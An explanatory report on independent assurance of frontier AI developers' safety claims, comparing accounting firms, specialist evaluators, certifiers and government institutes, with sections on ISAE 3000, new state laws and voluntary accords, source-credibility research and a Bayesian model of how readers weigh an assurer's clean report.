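# Who Is Believed When AI Safety Reports Are Independently Assured: Accounting Firms, Technical Auditors and Other Assurers

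## Assurance of AI safety claims and who provides it

Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, publish reports on the models' risks and safeguards. Assurance is an independent party's stated conclusion on a claim about these risks or safeguards, meant to raise confidence among people outside the company. The independent party, called the assurer, might be a large accounting firm such as Deloitte or EY, a specialist in testing AI models such as METR, a certification body or a government institute. The following sections examine whether readers believe a safety claim more when one type of assurer confirms it than when another does.

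No published experiment appears to have shown readers the same AI safety claim under different assurers' names. The closest evidence comes from sustainability reports, where companies have long hired both accountants and engineering or consulting firms to check their figures, and researchers have compared how readers respond to each. There is also a smaller body of work on trust in AI audits. Most of this research measures perceived credibility, which is how far readers believe a report. A famous name could raise perceived credibility without improving assurance quality, which is how likely the assurer is to find a false claim and report it.

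### What a safety report contains

A developer that releases a new model usually publishes a system card describing the model, the tests staff ran for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, and the safeguards they added. Most large developers also have a safety framework, a standing policy on which risks they will test for and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish such a framework and transparency reports, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In Illinois, the report on a new model must cover its capabilities, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI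 Systems* notes, the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

AI safety reports contain claims such as "we completed the tests our safety framework requires before release". This is a very modest claim, since the developer promises nothing about the results, but readers still cannot check it. They would need a list of the tests the framework required for that model, the date each one finished, and proof that staff ran them on the released version, not an earlier one. They would probably also want to know whether anyone repeated a test after a bad result.

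*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that outsiders seldom learn the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. It argues that more transparency would help only up to a point, because developers have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential and because the details take expertise to interpret. Several of its authors work for organisations that test models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in concluding that outside experts should examine the details instead. Still, the point about confidentiality is hard to dispute, since a full account of a bioweapons test would help people who want to build such weapons.

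A statement that outsiders tested a model can be true and still omit important facts, such as how much time they had. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates the biology capabilities of AI models, five business days with the Astra model before public release. SecureBio got four and cut the scope of its assessment, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The public knows this only because SecureBio chose to publish it. Under a voluntary standard that SecureBio reports against, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

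### The parties to an engagement

Accountants have established terms for this situation. An engagement under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information, has five roles, as Brown (2026) explains in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*.

| Role | What the party does | In the example of the completed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Owns the thing under examination | The developer, which runs the testing programme |
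| Measurer or evaluator | Compares that thing with the criteria | Usually the developer's own safety staff, sometimes an outside testing group |
| Engaging party | Commissions the work | Usually the developer, possibly a regulator or a large customer |
| Practitioner | Gives the independent conclusion | The assurer |
| Intended users | Rely on the conclusion | Customers, investors, insurers, regulators, the public |

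A developer often fills the first three roles, so the independence of the arrangement depends on the fourth. Engaging the assurer also gives the developer some control over the result. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically give outsiders access to non-public information through one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

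The practitioner also needs criteria for judging the claim. Under ISAE 3000 these must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and nobody can audit "the model is safe" against such criteria. For the claim about completed tests, the criteria come from the developer's own framework. This works well if the framework names the tests and sets their deadlines. If the developer has promised only "appropriate testing", almost any amount of testing would make the claim true, and a conscientious assurer should decline the work or insist on a more specific claim.

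Brown distinguishes attestation engagements, in which somebody else does the measuring and the practitioner gives assurance on the result, from direct engagements, in which the practitioner also does the measuring. If the developer's staff record which required tests were done and the assurer checks that record, the engagement is attestation. If the assurer compares the raw logs with the framework itself, the engagement is direct. An outside group that runs some of the tests on the developer's behalf is doing neither, because it has helped with the measuring and somebody else would have to check its part along with the rest.

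### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurers offer two levels of assurance. The lower, limited assurance, requires less work, and the assurer words its conclusion negatively. For the claim about completed tests, the assurer might interview the head of testing, read the internal summary and compare the dates of a few tests with the release date. It would then report that nothing came to its attention to suggest that the developer had skipped a required test.

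Reasonable assurance takes more extensive work and leads to a positive statement. Here the assurer would want to trace every required test to its logs, confirm which version of the model staff tested, and ask about any test they stopped or repeated. It could then write that, in its opinion, the developer completed the tests in all material respects. This assurance is high but not absolute, since a careful auditor could still fail to detect well-forged logs.

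Neither conclusion covers the quality of the tests, so a developer with a weak framework could receive reasonable assurance on this claim every year. Whether ordinary readers notice the difference between "they ran the tests" and "the model is safe" is a separate question, and an important one for research on belief.

Brundage and colleagues propose a further scale for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels that grade how much of a company an auditor examines and how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. They put the best current practice at the first level and recommend that the leading developers aim for the second in the near term. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. A developer could therefore get a positively worded opinion from an auditor that relied heavily on what the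 developer chose to show it.

### Evaluation, red-teaming and certification

People use "audit" loosely for several activities that produce different results. In an evaluation, researchers give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to produce a finding about the model, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to make the model or its safeguards fail. This produces a list of the failures they found, but the list may be short only because they had little time.

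Certification confirms that a product or management system meets a published standard. The main standard for AI management is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers governance structures, policies, risk management and documentation. Brown objects to relying on it because readers learn about the organisation from the certificate but very little about how its systems behave. A company with excellent governance documents can still deploy a hiring model that produces biased results, and a management system audit will not detect the bias.

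In the running example, the evaluations are the required tests, and red-teaming may be one of them. A certificate could show that the developer has a proper procedure for scheduling tests and recording results. Of these activities, only assurance ends in an independent conclusion on whether the developer completed the tests before this release. Real engagements don't always separate these activities. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, define frontier AI auditing to include both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against standards.

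### The types of assurer

**Large accounting firms.** The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. They typically issue an assurance report, which gives a formal conclusion at a stated level of assurance under their profession's standards. Their closest experience to AI safety comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits that cover their recommendation and moderation algorithms. The European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance. According to Brown, the Big Four firms that took part could handle the procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk management process and followed its own policies. The field struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because it largely lacked criteria for judging that.

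Brown has an interest in this approach, since his firm, BABL AI, lobbied for the Commission to take it and sells training to algorithm auditors. But he is admitting a weakness in a system he favours, which makes his account more believable. If he is right, accounting firms should be able to handle a procedural claim like "we completed the tests our safety framework requires", but would have much more trouble with "the model cannot help a novice build a weapon". The firms evidently see a market here, since EY was advising company boards on AI oversight by November 2026, in Smith, Link and colleagues' *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026).

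**Specialist technical auditors** base their credibility on their expertise in testing AI systems, and many prefer to call themselves evaluators. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, is among the best known, and SecureBio does similar work on biology. These organisations typically issue an evaluation report describing what they tested, under what conditions, and what they found. Some publish their reports in full on their websites. The reports do not usually give a formal conclusion of limited or reasonable assurance, so readers may have to judge from the findings whether the developer's claim is true.

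**Certification bodies** issue certificates against a published standard, and are often accredited themselves. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited AI assurance and certifies companies against ISO standards. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) has created its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. A certificate is easy to recognise and compare, and a customer can ask every supplier for the same one, but it is poorly suited to a novel claim about one particular model.

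**Government institutes.** The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute test models under agreements with developers. They typically produce technical findings, which they may publish only in part. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their new models before release (*US to assess new AI models before their release*, The Star, 2026). These were renegotiated versions of Biden-era arrangements. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors alongside such institutes because they doubt that governments alone would have enough technical expertise, capacity and agility.

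**Joint teams.** An accounting firm could give the conclusion while technical specialists do the testing. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia wherever one organisation lacks the necessary breadth. Schellman's chief executive argues similarly in Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, assurance professionals know how to assess controls and evidence, and neither background alone qualifies someone to judge everything. Working examples are scarce. The closest is an offering Desai describes from AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. It combines a SOC 2 examination, an accountant's report on a company's controls over matters such as security, with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly technical retesting. However, it is designed for companies that sell AI agents, not for assuring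 a frontier developer's safety claims.

### New demand for assurers

Until 2026, a developer could choose whether to bring in an outside assurer. New rules and pledges have begun to change that, but they mostly don't specify which type of assurer to use.

Illinois acted first with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins, any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire an independent outsider to audit its compliance annually. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to demonstrate that their processes work.

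Lawyers differ somewhat on what the audit covers. DLA Piper (2026), quoting the statute, ties it to the section on safety frameworks, while Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says it covers the Act's obligations generally and the developer's internal controls for meeting them. On either reading, the auditor would have to judge something very like the claim about completed tests.

Skadden reports that the Act requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The first requirement describes a specialist, while the second uses the language of accountancy. In principle, an accounting firm that hired enough AI researchers could meet both, as could a testing group that learned to audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)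 says the Act also has rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The technology vendor Carahsoft summarises these as a ban on any financial interest in the developer and a duty to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

When Illinois passed its law, neither California nor New York required an audit. In October 2026 California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a process for validating AI auditors, according to a brief description in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Validation establishes who is fit to audit but does not by itself oblige a developer to hire an auditor, so it complements the Illinois approach more than it copies it. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its legislature told a commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for "independent verification organizations" would be feasible. In Britain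 the government has put £11 million into an AI assurance innovation fund and wants a recognised profession with its own code of ethics. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants that profession to be "plural rather than in the hands of a few consultancies", as quoted by Brown.

Some developers have offered more than the law requires. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

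Within days Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. NPR reports that Accenture's staff will have employee-like access and that the firm has a separate business relationship with Anthropic. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement. Accenture is neither one of the accounting firms that dominate financial audit nor one of the small groups that built the field of model testing, and no one knows how its name affects readers' belief in Anthropic's claims.

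On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. It sets out four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team to make sure those controls work, an outside check, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. For the outside check, each company is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

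Accountants have spent decades examining questions like whether controls operate as intended, but the words "or evaluator" admit a group like METR on equal terms. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and they set no qualifications for the role. They did commit to meeting regularly and establishing standards and best practices.

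On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set dates, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company has until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. On that timetable, the companies will choose their auditors before settling the minimum standards for the controls those auditors are to examine.

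## How an assurer's identity changes what a reader believes

Hardly anyone who reads an assurance report sees the work behind it. A clean report on a developer's claim that it completed the tests its safety framework requires looks the same whether the assurer spent a month or an afternoon examining the test logs. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) argues that a fuller description of the work would not help much because readers could not check that either, so they rely on the assurer's name.

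On this account, readers give all of an audit firm's work the same credibility because they cannot observe how thorough the firm was on each engagement. If the same is true of AI, a firm's reputation for auditing financial statements might lend credibility to claims about bioweapons tests, whether or not the firm has the skill to assess them.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

Psychologists use the term source credibility for the qualities of a messenger that make people accept a message. A Macmillan psychology textbook defines a credible source as both expert and trustworthy.

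In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students articles on four current controversies, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students saw an article under a name that most of them trusted, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Others saw the same text under a name they distrusted, such as the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Opinions moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases with trusted sources and 6.6% with distrusted ones. Students did about equally well on a factual quiz either way, so they seem to have absorbed the same material but accepted less of it from distrusted sources.

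The main analysis covered only 61 students, and on one topic, the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. Every version named a source, so the experiment cannot show whether Oppenheimer's name increased persuasion or Pravda's reduced it. This gap matters for assurance because a developer would want to know whether a particular assurer's name is better than none.

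The effect did not last beyond four weeks, by which time the net shift had fallen to about 12% for trusted sources and risen to about 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggest that the students remembered the content but no longer connected it with the source. An assurer's influence on whether people believe a safety claim could fade in the same way once people repeat the claim without mentioning who checked it.

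Oppenheimer and Pravda differed in both expertise and honesty. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, separated expertise from honesty by asking 121 students to value hypothetical used cars. For most cars, students saw the standard guide price, an estimate from somebody who had inspected the car, or both. The inspector was an ordinary driver, somebody with some repair training or an expert mechanic, and was either independent or a friend of the buyer or seller.

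Students judging a car's fair price gave more weight to experts and corrected for bias. They treated a $500 estimate from the seller's friend as if it were about $459, and the same estimate from the buyer's friend as if it were about $538. With a guide price of $450 and an independent inspector's estimate of $700, the researchers' fitted weights imply a valuation of about $640 if the inspector was an expert mechanic, and about $530 if he was an ordinary driver.

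Bias also mattered more when the source was an expert. Relative to a weight of 1 for the guide price, an independent expert's estimate had a weight of 4.33, and an estimate from an expert who was the seller's friend had a weight of 2.77. Ordinary drivers' estimates had weights below 1, regardless of whom the drivers were friends with. If readers treat assurers similarly, a specialist who seems too close to the developer will lose a lot of influence, and an assurer who knows little about AI will gain little from being independent.

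Readers' own interests and opinions also affect what they believe. Students who advised the buyer gave more weight to the lower of two estimates, while those who advised the seller gave more to the higher. Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, found that a highly credible source could help persuasion, hinder it or make no difference, and suggested that the audience's initial opinion mattered. A safety campaigner and an investor in the developer might therefore respond differently to the same assurer.

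### Discovering a false claim and reporting it

Accounting researchers make a similar distinction. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. For a safety claim, the joint probability is d × r, where d is the probability that the assurer discovers a false claim and r is the probability that the assurer reports it once discovered.

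Expertise mostly affects d and trustworthiness mostly affects r. The match isn't perfect, since d also depends on access. An expert tester will have a lower d with four days of access than with five.

The words "market assessed" make the definition about what investors think of an auditor. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, omits them, which makes the definition about how good the auditor really is. Perceived credibility depends on the values of d and r that readers have in mind, while assurance quality depends on the true values.

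### Why size might protect independence

DeAngelo argued that large audit firms are more independent, and Simunic and Stein set out her reasoning. Auditors bid low to win a new client and lose money in the first year. They earn it back later, when knowing the company makes the work cheaper. This gives the client some power over them, because it can threaten to leave and end those later profits. But an auditor who gives in may lose other clients if this becomes known, and a large firm has many more to lose. The profits from all its clients serve as a "collateral bond" for its honesty.

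By this reasoning, a testing group that depends on a handful of frontier developers for its income should worry readers more than a Big Four firm should. But a large firm's size may protect its independence less than it appears to, because a single office may still depend heavily on one big client (Reynolds and Francis, 2000, *Does Size Matter?*).

Simunic and Stein were not convinced by the argument. Nobody had shown that audits become cheaper in the way it requires, and they found the link between a firm's size and its chance of discovering a breach very vague. They also thought large and small firms were unlikely to differ much in deliberate dishonesty, because an auditor who hides a known error commits fraud, and the prospect of prison or a lost licence probably outweighs any concern about future fees. In their view, the chance of reporting a discovered breach (r) is much the same across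 audit firms, and firms differ mainly in their chance of discovering one (d).

Sirois's later paper *Auditor size and audit quality revisited* connects size with d by modelling the Big Four as competing through investment in audit technology, which affects both their size and their quality. This is a reason to expect large firms to be good at financial audits, but not much of a reason to expect them to be good at judging a hacking evaluation unless they have invested in that too.

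### A firm that readers can sue

The rival explanation for the appeal of large audit firms is their wealth. Lennox (1999), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Size*, compared DeAngelo's reputation hypothesis with the "deep pockets" hypothesis, which holds that large auditors are more accurate because they have more wealth at risk in court. He examined litigation and the market shares of auditors who had and had not been criticised, and his findings favoured the deep pockets hypothesis.

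In that version, the threat of a lawsuit makes the auditor more careful, so d and r both rise. Readers might also see the auditor as a kind of insurer who will compensate them if the claim is false. Insurance gives them a reason to act on the claim but no extra reason to believe it. An investor could buy shares because Deloitte signed the report without thinking the signature makes the report more likely to be true. Researchers could therefore find that an auditor's signature affects whether people say they would invest but not whether they say they believe the report.

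Simunic and Stein called the insurance role "dubious" because auditors can defend themselves by showing that they took due care, though they noted that recent court decisions might be strengthening it. Regulators also rarely pursue auditors. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the auditor who had signed the accounts in 93 of 533 misstatement cases, or 17%. The commission was less likely to name one of the largest firms, though this could mean that those firms do better audits. The insurance would be worth even less for frontier AI, since no accounting firm could pay for the catastrophes people worry about most.

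### Updating on a clean report

Suppose a reader thinks a claim has probability p of being true before seeing any report, and that true claims always pass. A false claim passes unless the assurer both discovers the problem and reports it, so it passes with probability 1 − dr. By Bayes' rule, the reader's belief after a clean report should be:

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − dr))

Simunic and Stein apply the same rule to financial statements. The numbers below are invented, and p is 0.6 throughout.

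| Assurer | Perceived d | Perceived r | d × r | Belief after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Specialist technical auditor | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Joint team | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Accounting firm, if readers think it more expert | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.73 |

The 0.67 can be worked out from 100 such claims, of which 60 are true and 40 false. All 60 true claims get clean reports. The accounting firm discovers and reports 27% of the false ones, or about 11, and the other 29 also get clean reports. So 60 of the 89 clean reports, or 67%, are on true claims.

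Readers with these estimates should believe the specialist more than the accounting firm, even though they think the accounting firm is much more likely to report what it finds. But raising their estimate of the accounting firm's d from 0.3 to 0.5 is enough to make its clean report slightly more convincing than the specialist's.

The type of claim could easily make a large difference to an assurer's credibility, since an accounting firm may seem far more expert on a procedural claim than on one about what a model can do. There may be no general answer to which assurer readers should believe.

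Because the formula multiplies expertise (d) by honesty (r), greater honesty increases belief more when the assurer is more expert. Raising r from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.08 to belief when d is 0.7, but only 0.03 when d is 0.3. Birnbaum and Stegner found a similar pattern with used cars, although the students in their study were combining price estimates rather than judging whether a claim was true.

The assurer also matters less to readers who already trust the developer. At p = 0.9, the accounting firm's clean report gives 0.92 and the specialist's 0.94. This difference would be hard to detect in an experiment whose participants already trust the developer.

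### What the formula leaves out

**Familiar names.** Many readers will not do anything like this calculation. Chaiken (1980) contrasts detailed thinking about a message with a heuristic view of persuasion, in which people rely on simple rules. "The Big Four are reliable" is one such rule. A reader who follows it has no separate views about d and r, and might not care that the firm had never tested a model. Even professionals may judge partly by familiarity. Simunic and Stein describe a study by Shockley and Holt in which bank finance chiefs distinguished between the big audit firms largely by their share of the banking market. Market share could indicate expertise in banking, but it also determines which names a banker hears most often.

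**False alarms.** Simunic and Stein assume that true claims pass because an auditor who sees a worrying result will keep looking until the mistake becomes clear. A specialist with a few days of access may not be able to do that. If the specialist in the table wrongly failed one true claim in ten, belief after a clean report would fall only slightly, from 0.72 to 0.70. Belief after a bad report would change more, from 0 to about 0.26, so a bad report would no longer be conclusive.

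**Qualified conclusions.** An assurer might report that the developer completed every required test except two, which staff ran on an earlier version of the model. This is neither a pass nor a fail, so the reader has to decide how much the exception matters.

In the formula, the choice of assurer is unrelated to whether the claim is true, but the developer usually makes that choice. If a developer can try two equally good specialists in turn and publish whichever report is clean, 82% of false claims will receive a clean report instead of 58%, provided the second specialist's chance of catching a false claim does not depend on what the first one found. A reader's belief in the claim after a clean report should then be 0.65, lower than after one from the accounting firm.

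A company's freedom to choose its assurer can also help the reader, because hiring a demanding one when assurance is voluntary is itself a good sign. Simunic and Stein imagine a buyer considering ten similar companies, three of which have overstated their cash flow. If the buyer offers an average price, only the three dishonest owners will accept. He therefore offers only what a dishonest owner's company is worth, which gives the seven honest owners a reason to pay for an auditor he will believe.

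Once the law requires an audit, as it will in Illinois, a developer with something to hide has to hire an auditor and would presumably prefer a lenient one. There is some evidence from other markets that weak applicants seek out seals of approval. The evidence from financial audit is more encouraging. In an essay, Erinc and Angela Pettinicchio found that companies on average preferred auditors who had done better in inspections by the US audit regulator. But those companies could see the inspection findings, and no comparable record exists for AI assurers.

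### When readers are wrong about the assurer

Readers can only use the d and r they perceive, so a clean report may persuade them more than it should. If they think the accounting firm's d is 0.5 when it is really 0.3, they will give the claim a probability of 0.73 when only 0.67 is justified. The error can be much more serious, as in one of Simunic and Stein's examples, where a reader expects an auditor to catch 99% of material errors and concludes that the accounts have a 1% chance of being wrong. The auditor's work would in fact catch only 90%, so the true chance is 9%.

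Better information about assurers would help, but regulators, investors and researchers still debate how to define and measure audit quality (Christensen et al., 2016). In Christensen et al.'s survey, individual investors judged it by the auditor's competence, while audit professionals judged it by compliance with standards. An accounting firm that followed every standard in an AI engagement could therefore be satisfied with its work, while investors who doubted that its staff understood the model were unimpressed.

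Even well-placed people can have trouble judging audit quality. For *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of audit committees, the board committees that oversee a company's auditors, and 19 said that audit quality in the market was strong. But inspectors reported a deficiency rate of 46%. The committee members could still have been right, because serious misstatements have been fairly rare since 2007, and an auditor can skip necessary work on accounts that happen to be correct.

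Companies sometimes have to restate their audited accounts, which gives investors some evidence of how often auditors miss errors. A false claim about completed safety tests might never be discovered, in which case readers who overrated the assurer would have no reason to change their minds.

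## The standards each type of assurer works to

Readers seldom see an assurer's work, but they can usually find out which rules the assurer follows. Rules on competence and evidence should raise the chance that an assurer finds a false claim, and rules on independence should raise the chance that it reports one. Accountants have detailed rules on all three. Certifiers follow a different set, and specialist technical auditors have almost no mandatory rules.

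### Accountants and ISAE 3000

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that accountants use in many countries. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the one that would normally apply to an AI safety claim. Other professions can use it too, provided they follow ethical and quality rules at least as demanding as the accountants' and name those rules in their reports.

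The partner in charge must have assurance skills "developed through extensive training and practical application", which rules out even an expert AI tester who has no training in assurance. The partner needs only enough competence in the subject itself to take responsibility for the conclusion, so a career auditor with a working knowledge of AI testing could qualify. The partner can bring in outside experts, but keeps full responsibility for the conclusion and has to understand the experts' field well enough to evaluate their work. For example, an accounting partner who hired a specialist to examine a developer's hacking tests would still have to judge whether the specialist had examined them well.

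The standard relies on a code from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) for its independence requirements. The code lists five threats to independence: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. A firm would face a self-interest threat if it earned much of its income from one developer, and a self-review threat if it had helped design the developer's tests. It must then apply safeguards until a reasonable and informed outsider would probably think the problem solved, so the appearance of independence matters as well as the auditor's state of mind.

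ISAE 3000 requires the assurer to get enough evidence of good enough quality, and to consider anything that contradicts the claim. For limited assurance, it can rely more on interviews and on checking whether figures look plausible. But if something suggests that the claim may be materially wrong, it must keep working until it can settle the matter. For reasonable assurance, it also has to examine the developer's internal controls, such as those that stop staff from releasing a model before the last test finishes. If it can't get enough evidence for reasonable assurance, it can't switch to limited assurance and must instead qualify its conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. If SecureBio had been working under ISAE 3000 when it got four days with OpenAI's Astra model instead of five, it would have had to decide whether the lost day required one of these steps.

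The evidence for a claim that a developer completed its required tests is mostly logs and dates. Claims about how a model behaves are harder to verify, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Brown points out that nobody has settled how many responses make a sufficient sample. If a model gives dangerous help once in every 1,000 attempts on average, an assurer who made 300 attempts would have a 74% chance of seeing none, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

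ISAE 3000 also controls the wording of the report. The assurer must identify the criteria, describe the work, and give its conclusion separately from any recommendations. A limited assurance report must state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. If a problem is confined to a few tests, the assurer might give a qualified conclusion, which confirms the claim "except for" those tests. It would give an adverse conclusion if the problem undermined the whole claim, and a disclaimer if it could not get enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

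Under the standard, the assurer must keep a file that an experienced outsider could follow, and its firm must apply the quality-management standard ISQM 1, which has replaced the one named in the 2013 text. The assurance standard does not set up a body to inspect the file, so whether anyone does depends on the country and its professional bodies. The inspectors whose findings investors know best look at audits of financial statements, so a good record with them is only indirect evidence about a firm's AI work.

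### American attestation standards and SOC 2

American accountants use the attestation standards of their professional body, the AICPA. Brown considers these standards equivalent in substance to ISAE 3000. According to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, accountants' licences require them to have the necessary expertise on their teams. For AI, this includes an understanding of computer code, data security, and how to test and monitor a system after its release. The article's confident claim that accountants can meet this requirement is unsurprising, since it promotes them for AI work in a magazine the AICPA publishes. American firms that do attestation work generally undergo peer review, in which another accounting firm examines a sample of their engagements, usually every three years.

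The best-known product of these standards is the SOC 2 report. A comment letter to the CPPA, California's privacy regulator, explains that besides security, the accountant can examine a service company's controls over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The more thorough version of the report covers how the controls worked over a period of months, not just whether they existed on one day.

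SOC 2 has an advantage over most AI work because the AICPA has already published its criteria, the Trust Services Criteria. KPMG expects forthcoming changes to these criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Under the current criteria, an examiner might check that staff approved a software change before it went live, but would have no particular reason to ask whether a required test of a model's bioweapons risk took place.

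### A sustainability standard open to other professions

In November 2024, the IAASB issued ISSA 5000, a sustainability assurance standard for accountants and the engineers and consultants who compete with them. It stands alone, so people who have never used the accountants' other standards can apply it, and the IAASB (2025) calls it "profession agnostic".

The IAASB's standard requires assurers to comply with the IESBA code and to belong to a firm that applies ISQM 1. They can follow other rules only if "an appropriate authority has determined" that these are at least as demanding. ISAE 3000 also accepts equally demanding rules, but its text does not require an authority to have approved them. If the IAASB wrote a similar standard for AI, a testing group such as METR would have to adopt the accountants' rules or find an authority willing to approve its own.

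According to the *Joint IAASB IESBA FAQs on Sustainability Assurance* (2025), the special independence standards for sustainability in IESBA's code of ethics apply only to engagements with the same level of public interest as a financial audit. For other engagements, the two boards encourage non-accountants to use the code's independence rules for ordinary assurance work. Non-accountants who don't use the code at all must follow rules that an authority has approved.

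ISSA 5000 applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, and to information as at a specific date on or after that day, according to the IAASB's (2025) guidance for the European Union. A company that reports by calendar year would therefore normally first come under it with its report for 2027. Some countries started earlier, including Australia, whose version took effect for periods from January 2025.

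In September 2026, the IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* listed 24 jurisdictions that had adopted ISSA 5000 or an equivalent. Many did so through accountants' institutes, and in Japan and Saudi Arabia the requirement applies to members of the national accounting body. So although the standard is open to every profession, it may apply mostly to accountants. The European Union is developing its own standard based on ISSA 5000, and the AICPA is aligning its attestation standards with it.

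AI safety claims still fall under ISAE 3000. ISSA 5000 is relevant to them mainly as a precedent for how a standard-setter could admit specialists without dropping its rules on ethics and quality.

### Certifiers and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's AI management system. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which requires them to be impartial and bars them from consulting on management systems.

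Accreditation bodies can also assess certifiers, an outside check that few other assurers have. Sensiba, an accounting firm that also certifies management systems, reports that the American accreditor ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024. ISO/IEC 42006 had not yet come out, so the first certifiers were accredited without a dedicated standard for their AI work.

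The certifier examines documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. It then issues a certificate of conformity for a stated scope, but the certificate does not express a level of assurance equivalent to limited or reasonable assurance. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance visit each year, so a developer that releases several models a year could hold a valid certificate that predates most of its models.

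### AIUC-1 and the joint offering for AI agents

AI agents are systems that take actions, such as changing a customer's records or sending money. An agent's wrong action can set off others before anyone corrects it. Schellman, which audits companies against the AIUC-1 standard, argues that the established governance frameworks predate widespread concern about agents. AIUC-1 covers data protection, limits on what an agent may do, resistance to attack and prevention of errors. The company AIUC owns the standard and updates it every quarter.

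This comes closer to assessing how a system behaves than ISO/IEC 42001 does, although a company can meet some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone. Auditors need authorisation to use the standard, apparently from AIUC itself. AIUC benefits when more companies seek certificates, so it is a less independent check on auditors than a national accreditor.

AIUC-1 certificates are already appearing in marketing. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, announced in a press release that Schellman had certified it. Fieldguide described the certificate as proof that its agents "operate safely in the high-stakes engagement environments" where accountants work. This claim is broader than saying that the agents met AIUC-1's requirements when Schellman tested them, and customers are more likely to read the press release than the standard.

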